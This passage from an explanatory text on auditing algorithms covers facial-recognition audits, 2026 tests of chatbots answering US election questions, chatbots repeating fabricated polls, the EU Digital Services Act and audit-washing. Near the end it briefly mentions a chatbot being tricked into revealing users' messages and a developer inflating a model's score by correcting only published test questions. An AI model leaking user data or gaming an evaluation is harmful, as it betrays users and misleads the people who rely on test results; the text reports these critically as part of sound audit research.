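The study named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos.

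| Company | Named in 2018? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a lot, most of all for the group the audit had highlighted. This fits the explanation that public embarrassment made them fix the problem, and Birhane and colleagues credit the study with meaningful improvements.

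The evidence for this explanation is fairly good but incomplete, because nobody has a first result for Amazon or Kairos. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% at first, it would have fallen by about 19 points without the company being named, roughly as much as Microsoft's and IBM's did. If the rate had been 31%, it would not have fallen at all, and the case for the audit's influence would be much stronger. An investigator who wants to measure the effect of publicity should therefore test some companies in the first round without naming them, though keeping quiet about a harmful product for the sake of a comparison is hard to justify.

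The companies could also have improved their systems specifically on photographs like those in the test. Testing the systems on new photographs taken in ordinary conditions would help rule this out.

These results are now historical. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that infers gender. Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from identifying them, so neither study measured how often police software picks out the wrong person. Anyone who claims that a current product misidentifies people needs an up-to-date test of identification.

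### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what people really ask. By late October, they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

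Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The announcement doesn't give the sample size, which readers would need to judge how reliable the ranking is.

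Voting rules suit this kind of audit well. Official sources give the right answers, so there is less to dispute than there was with COMPAS, and the harm of sending a voter to the polls on the wrong day is obvious.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported the companies' responses. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

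Developers had raised this objection before. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reported how election officials and AI experts rated answers from five models in early 2024. The testers had used developer interfaces, and a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't exactly match what an ordinary user would see. *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* (Burke, 2024) reported that he said programmers who build on Meta's model should read the company's guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections.

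The objection is reasonable, because a consumer product may add instructions, filters or election notices that the developer interface leaves out. But it shows only that the results could differ. An auditor could test this by asking both versions the same 200 questions on the same day. Suppose the developer interface alone gets 20 questions wrong and the consumer product alone gets ten wrong. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so it would be weak evidence that the interface matters. If the split were 40 to five, the developer would have a good case that the published error rate was unfair to its product.

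Even then, the first result would have some meaning, because other companies use developer interfaces to build products for customers who also vote. The report would only need to say which users it describes.

An earlier test can't resolve the dispute over Claude. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June 2026 test in which six models each answered 150 English questions about voting in ten states. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%. With samples this large, a 25-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's, so if the interface was at fault in October, it may also have been at fault in June. They list this among their study's limitations.

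The headline figures from these tests aren't comparable, partly because each test counted different things as failures:

| Test | How testers reached the models | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angwin and colleagues, early 2024 | Developer interfaces | Participants rated more than half of the answers inaccurate |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Developer interfaces for five models, Meta's chatbot by hand | 12% of English answers outdated or wrong, and another 16% incomplete or unclear |
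| Gardner, October 2026 | Partly developer interfaces | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics wrong or outdated |

Chatbots may well have improved, but the change from more than 50% wrong to 13.9% is not a reliable measure of improvement. English results also may not apply to people who use other languages. In the June test, the share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English but 55% in Spanish.

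### Fabricated polls in 869 answers

Because the nonprofit had kept every chatbot answer, it could search them after a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted on 20 October that it had been fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the search found 869 answers quoting the firm's polls. Copilot had repeated the figures in 298 answers and Gemini in 13. Most of these answers cited websites that collect polls, which had listed the fake ones alongside real ones.

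Blaming the chatbots for all 869 would be harsh, because major news organisations had also used the polls and the chatbots could not have drawn on the firm's admission before it was made. A fairer test would measure how long each chatbot kept quoting the figures after 20 October. The case also shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility, since one firm invented the numbers, several websites republished them, and the chatbots presented them to voters as fact.

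### Which audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues studied which audits lead to real change. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms and consultancies. They concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact. After such investigations, the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for housing adverts, and a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients was no longer in use.

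Campaign groups also had notable successes, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The legal nonprofit Foxglove helped reverse the use of a British algorithm for grading school exams. The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Only 14% of the abstracts for studies of particular products, models or algorithms mentioned "accountability".

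The paper concludes that audits tend to have more impact when they name a specific target and make specific demands. It found that an audit's goals, design and communication mattered more than its timing or the type of auditor.

This advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weak. Birhane and colleagues chose ProPublica and The Markup to represent journalism because both were prominent, then compared them with a much less selective set of hundreds of academic papers. Nobody counted the newspaper investigations that led to nothing, so the study can't show how likely the next one is to succeed. Journalists may also pick problems that regulators are already prepared to act on.

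### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside investigators some of the access and legal support they normally lack. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules can apply to an AI system that is part of such a service, such as the software that chooses which posts people see.

At least once a year, each of these companies must assess how its service could contribute to certain harms, including the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, fundamental rights or children's wellbeing. It must also make this assessment before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

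An independent auditor then checks every year whether the company has met its duties. The company chooses and pays the auditor, whose fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. Birhane and colleagues classify these auditors as internal because they work under contract, and warn that such auditors can face conflicts of interest and pressure from the company.

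The company must publish the audit report and the risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential passages from the public versions, but must send the complete versions to the European Commission and its own national regulator. Illinois's law for frontier developers gives officials no equivalent right to complete versions.

The Act also lets researchers who study the listed risks ask companies for data that the public can already see. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security problem, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

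Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission issued its first fine, of €120 million, to X in December 2025, more than two years after the duties began for the largest platforms. It found that X had misled users with its blue ticks, kept an inadequate archive of adverts and obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last finding is encouraging for outside investigators because it shows that companies can be fined for shutting them out. But none of the findings concerned risk assessments or audits, so the decision gave companies little idea of how bad either would have to be before the Commission acted.

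### Audits as advertising

Some companies commission audits mainly to look responsible, which critics call audit-washing. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessments for campus and early-career recruitment, and defined the scope of the audit. It later said it would make changes, including dropping facial analysis, but according to Birhane and colleagues it did so only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics said HireVue misrepresented ORCAA's analysis, and that the audit was too general to support any specific demand.

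An audit can be accurate on a narrow question and still mislead people once the company markets it as proof that the product is fair. Similarly, a New York employer can advertise that an independent auditor checked its hiring tool, even if the published figures are very poor.

An auditor's contract should give it the right to approve any public description of its findings and to correct misleading ones without the client's permission. The contract should also require the company to state the audit's scope next to the verdict wherever it quotes it. To avoid being misled, readers can ask what finding would have embarrassed the company and whether the auditor could have made it. If a hiring tool's critics are worried about facial analysis and the auditor never examined it, a clean report should not reassure them.

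An audit commissioned for good publicity can still be useful. A company that wants praise may fix real problems to get it, provided the auditor can also publish bad results.

### What to publish, and when

Accountability depends on publishing evidence, but some evidence can hurt people. ProPublica's data helped others find its mistakes, but the data included court records about real defendants. An investigator can often remove names and exact dates from the public version and let other researchers see the full records under an agreement. Trade secrets deserve less protection when they are the only evidence of how a system treated someone. A regulator or court-appointed expert can still examine them privately, but readers must then trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence, as they do with METR's redacted reviews.

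How long an investigator should wait before publishing an unfixed flaw depends on who would be hurt by waiting. If a chatbot can be tricked into revealing its users' messages, the 90-day delay customary in software security makes sense. If the chatbot is giving voters the wrong deadline a week before an election, secrecy protects only the developer. The investigator should tell the developer and the election officials immediately and publish within a day or two. A biased hiring tool is closer to the election case, since applicants can't exploit the bias and the employer rejects more of them each week.

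Publishing the test questions creates a similar problem. De la Fuente and colleagues published all of theirs in English and Spanish, which lets anyone check whether the questions were fair but also lets a developer correct the answers to those questions and nothing else. An investigator who plans a follow-up could publish half the questions and keep the rest for the second test. If a chatbot's score then rises from 64% to 95% on the published questions but only to 70% on the others, its developer has mostly just corrected the answers to the published ones.
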